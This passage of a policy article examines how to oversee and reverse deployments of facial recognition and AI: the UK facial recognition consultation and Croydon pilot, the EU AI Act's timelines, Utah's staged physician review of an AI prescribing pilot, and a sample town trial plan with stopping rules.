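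Voters can decide instead, as Proposition 319 requires every ten years in Arizona cities that use cameras. But that is a long time for software. Between votes, a city could change suppliers twice and add new kinds of analysis. A vote at the end of each contract would come when it is cheapest for the city to drop the system.

### Britain ordered the vans first

British police had been using facial recognition for years before the government asked the public how to regulate it. According to dates given by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the government also announced a large expansion before the consultation ended.

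| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Met starts its pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon |
| December 4, 2025 | The government opens a consultation on a legal framework |
| January 2026 | The government announces 40 more vans |
| February 12, 2026 | The consultation closes |
| November 4, 2026 | The government responds and promises a law |
| November 17, 2026 | The biometrics commissioner is still waiting to see the bill |

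The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) set a 12-week deadline for the government's response, which took almost 38 weeks. Respondents could still influence the rules, but the government had already decided on the expansion.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and a new independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that this body could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, and also promises independent tests for bias and a legal code of practice. Police would be allowed to use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. That may not limit them much, since a wanted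 person could be present on almost any busy street in London.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code, how the law will define necessity, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The choice between law and code matters for reversibility because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an act of Parliament. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in the act, and detailed rules for particular technologies in secondary legislation. That would let ministers update the details as the technology changes without making the main protections easy to remove.

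A law passed after police have begun using facial recognition vans could also make the technology harder to remove. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force later resumed using it under revised policies. Explicit powers from Parliament would leave less room for that kind of legal challenge. The police have reason to want such powers. *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, argues that the present framework gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence.

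The evidence from Croydon is also weaker than it could have been. The Home Office credits the six-month pilot with 173 arrests and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. It gives no figure for a similar area without the cameras, so crime might have fallen anyway. The government had announced the extra vans before the pilot ended, so even a good evaluation would have come too late to inform that decision.

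Parliament can still tighten the plan. On November 25, the House of Commons opened an inquiry into whether police technology is delivering its intended benefits (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)). By contrast, Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that the Scottish government intends to make sure police use of facial recognition is lawful before it begins.

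### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

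The exceptions apply only where a country has passed a law allowing them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the requirements for police. Before using a system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Except for terrorist threats, police must be looking for a specific person, so a British-style van comparing every passer-by with a long watchlist would be hard to justify.

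Other risky uses of AI have later deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for systems such as those that decide who qualifies for public benefits. These rules now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The delayed rules include the rights assessment that many public bodies must carry out. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 27*, requires this assessment "prior to deploying" a system.

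Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits office that started using a system in November 2027 would have almost three years to comply. Another office that bought the same unchanged model in 2029 would also be exempt until the 2030 deadline. EU data protection law still requires a separate assessment before risky uses of personal data. But the exemption gives agencies a reason to deploy early, and it delays the new checks for the systems that staff and other agencies have had time to depend on.

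The EU's practical reason for the delay was that standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards explaining how companies should comply. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the rest were still being developed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

### Utah's doctors step back in stages

Oversight can also change as a system handles more cases. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, choosing only from a short list of medicines applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterward. After that, they check a weekly sample.

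This deals with Collingridge's dilemma sensibly, because control is tightest when doctors know least about the system. But 100 patients is a small test. If a system makes no errors in n cases, the highest error rate that would still be reasonably compatible with that result (at 95% confidence) is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and with none in 500 it could still be about 0.6%. If the AI made a serious mistake once in every 1,000 prescriptions, doctors would have a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500.

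A schedule for loosening control should therefore include a rule for tightening it. For example, if the state tolerates errors in 1% of prescriptions, it could bring back advance approval whenever doctors find at least four errors in the latest 100 prescriptions they checked. At a true error rate of 1%, a batch of 100 would trigger the rule by chance only about 2% of the time. At 5%, a batch would trigger it about three times in four, and at 10%, almost always.

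The size of the weekly sample also determines how soon doctors can check 100 prescriptions. At ten a week, they need ten weeks, and the AI keeps prescribing in the meantime. A single serious mistake, such as giving a pregnant patient a treatment that could harm the baby, should bring back advance approval at once. A major software update should do the same, because the first 500 patients tested a different version. The company would also need to keep enough doctors available to resume those approvals.

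### Could strict early control block something people would value?

Edinburgh asked residents to vote on a congestion charge in February 2005, before any trial. About 74% voted against it, and the city dropped the plan. Stockholm would probably have rejected its charge too if it had voted that year. We can't know whether Edinburgh's residents would have come to support the charge, but a vote before a trial can stop a system that people would later want to keep.

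Delay also causes harm that doesn't appear in complaints. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, keeping them off the roads means more injuries, and the people injured won't know that a rule was partly responsible. Demanding rules can also be hard to apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk AI systems and that the 2026 changes mostly gave more time without fixing this.

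This is a good argument against banning things until someone has proved them safe, but a weaker one against early oversight in general. A short rule that applies now may protect people better than a long one that keeps being postponed. Stockholm's approach also avoids Edinburgh's problem, because people can try the system before they vote. The main danger is that people come to support the system during the trial because of status quo bias, and switching it off before the decision reduces that risk.

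Oversight should be stricter where a mistake would do more serious or lasting harm. A poorly placed speed camera wastes some money and annoys drivers until the city moves it. A secret system that scores benefit claimants can ruin people before anyone notices, and a leaked face scan can't be replaced the way a stolen password can. Secret scoring systems and systems that collect face scans therefore need outside approval before even a small trial. For most other systems, a limited trial is a better start than a ban, provided there is already a plan for ending the trial.

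### A plan for one town

Suppose a town wants to put live facial recognition cameras in its center, as the Met did in Croydon. The plan could run like this:

| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 months and 1 month before | Survey the town and a comparison town |
| 0 | Switch the cameras on |
| 11 | Survey both towns again |
| 12 | Switch the cameras off and publish the results |
| 14 | Survey both towns a final time |
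| 15 | Hold a public council vote on whether to bring the cameras back |

**Baseline survey.** An independent pollster asks 2,000 people in each town whether they support police using live facial recognition in their town center, using the same wording every time. The first two surveys would show whether opinion dipped just before the launch. The pollster also asks whether people think objecting would make any difference, to help separate approval from resignation. With fresh samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference between the two towns' changes is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a rise like Stockholm's but not a change of a point or two.

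Two similar towns that both want cameras agree to toss a coin to decide which gets them first. The other town serves as the control area and gets the same number of extra officers without the cameras. Otherwise the officers' effect could be attributed to the cameras, as in the British Transport Police trial. The result from one pair of towns could be a local coincidence, so a government buying 40 vans should use many pairs.

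Under the stopping rule, someone outside the police suspends the cameras within a day if officers arrest the wrong person because of a match, if they search for anyone outside the agreed categories, or if three of any 100 alerts are wrong. POST reports that 10 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false. At that rate, only about one in 80 batches of 100 alerts would contain three or more errors by chance. Ten false alerts are far too few to show whether the system misidentifies some ethnic groups more often, so the town also needs independent test results before launch.

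The system deletes the face scans of people who don't match immediately, and police delete the watchlist at the end of each day. The police keep anonymous totals so that others can check the results. Within 30 days of the end of the trial, the police and the supplier delete all other data except evidence in open cases, and an outside auditor confirms the deletion. The contract bars the supplier from training software on the images.

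The contract lasts 12 months and doesn't renew automatically, so the council must make a fresh decision to keep the cameras. If it votes no or doesn't vote, the contract requires the supplier to remove them. A yes vote lasts three years, but adding cameras, searching for new kinds of suspects or installing a major software update requires another vote sooner.
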